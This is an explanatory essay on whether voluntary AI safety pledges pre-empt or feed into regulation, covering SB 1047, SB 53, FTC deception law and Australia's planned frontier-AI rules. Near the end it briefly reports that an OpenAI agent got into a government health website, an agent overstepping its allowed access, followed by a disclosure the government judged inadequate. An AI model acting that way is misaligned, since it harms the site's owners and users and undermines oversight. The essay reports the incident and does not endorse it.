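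Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the public is also better off, with 7 instead of 6. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this account in American data on toxic releases, which fell more where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was presumably greater.

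The public gains only if the safeguards are real. If a pledge appears to be worth 7 but delivers 2, people who trust it will not campaign, and will end up 4 worse off than if they had campaigned and gained 6. An AI developer can also quickly revise its safety framework once the campaign ends, whereas a chemical company is unlikely to remove a filter it has already installed.

The model also predicts that companies will offer more when people are angry, because angry people organise more easily. If the cost of a campaign falls from 4 to 1, companies must provide safeguards worth more than 9 to prevent it. The timing of the White House accord fits this prediction, since six companies signed it after months of alarming incidents. But they might have signed for other reasons, and the president who invited them opposed stricter regulation anyway.

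Lobbying provides more direct evidence. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols and made them liable for some serious harms. Within months of promising at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have made that promise legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's liability rules and audits went beyond the Seoul text, so a company could consistently keep the pledge and oppose the bill.

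In March 2025 OpenAI came closer to the strategy that Maxwell and colleagues describe by proposing that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. In July Meta, which had also signed at Seoul, declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, citing legal uncertainty.

Other members of the same coalitions have asked for binding rules. Anthropic endorsed a later California bill, and in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that only wanted to prevent regulation wouldn't ask for this, though one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs might.

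### How a promise became law in California

California made the main Seoul promise law through SB 53. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised by February 2025 | Required |
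| Follow it | Promised | Required |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company |
| Changing it | The company publishes the changes and reasons | The company must publish material changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Stopping if risks are too high | Promised | Required only if the company's own framework says so |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for each violation |

SB 53 therefore made the promise more durable and added a penalty, but it required little more than companies had already promised. The maximum fine for one violation is less than OpenAI's average revenue over two and a half hours in 2024. The law also still allows a company to weaken its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

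The idea predates Seoul. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit. The pledge probably still helped SB 53, because companies that have promised to publish a framework can't easily argue that doing so is impractical. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it made the related argument that leading companies already had such frameworks and a law would stop them from abandoning the practice under competitive pressure.

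Legislators elsewhere made similar choices. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to adopt a safety framework as a way to comply with the binding AI Act. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols from January 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors.

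Failures of voluntary cooperation can also build support for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, a first for a major model. Fladgate reports that this increased pressure on the British government to give the institute a basis in law. In California, Newsom gave an expert group two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

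### When a broken promise is deception

A government can punish some broken promises without passing an AI law. American law bans "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, including statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Ferguson has said that the FTC's work on AI companies focuses on marketing that overstates what a product can do.

Facebook's privacy promises are an example. The FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order to stop misleading users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty came only after the order was in place because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

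It is much easier to prove that a company lied about an auditor than that it lacked prudence, so deception law gives AI companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, such as "will aim to". SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish specific frameworks and banning materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow them, even if no customer relied on those statements.

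Officials may also check companies' claims more actively. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that the government wouldn't just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. According to MeriTalk, he suggested auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance.

### The position in December 2026

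Three bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, were pending in Congress in December 2026. Any of them could change what the White House accord means in practice if it penalised companies that fail to hire an auditor or required companies to publish the auditor's findings.

On 10 November the Australian government said it would pass laws covering all frontier AI companies operating in the country, create a new regulator and impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Four resemble pledges that companies had already made: securing their models, managing serious risks, admitting independent evaluators and publishing safety frameworks. The other two would require companies to report incidents rapidly and adapt to new standards.

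The pledges gave Australian officials examples of duties that developers had already accepted, but an incident better explains the timing of the government's plans. An OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, and the government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It announced the plans the day it released the recommendations of a review of the intrusion.

The government hasn't yet decided which companies count as frontier developers, how quickly they must report an incident or how large the penalties will be. It has agreed to explore limits on using a company's own incident report against it. Without such limits, a developer that reports a near miss may give the regulator evidence for a prosecution. If the limits are too broad, a developer could escape punishment for a serious failure by reporting it first.
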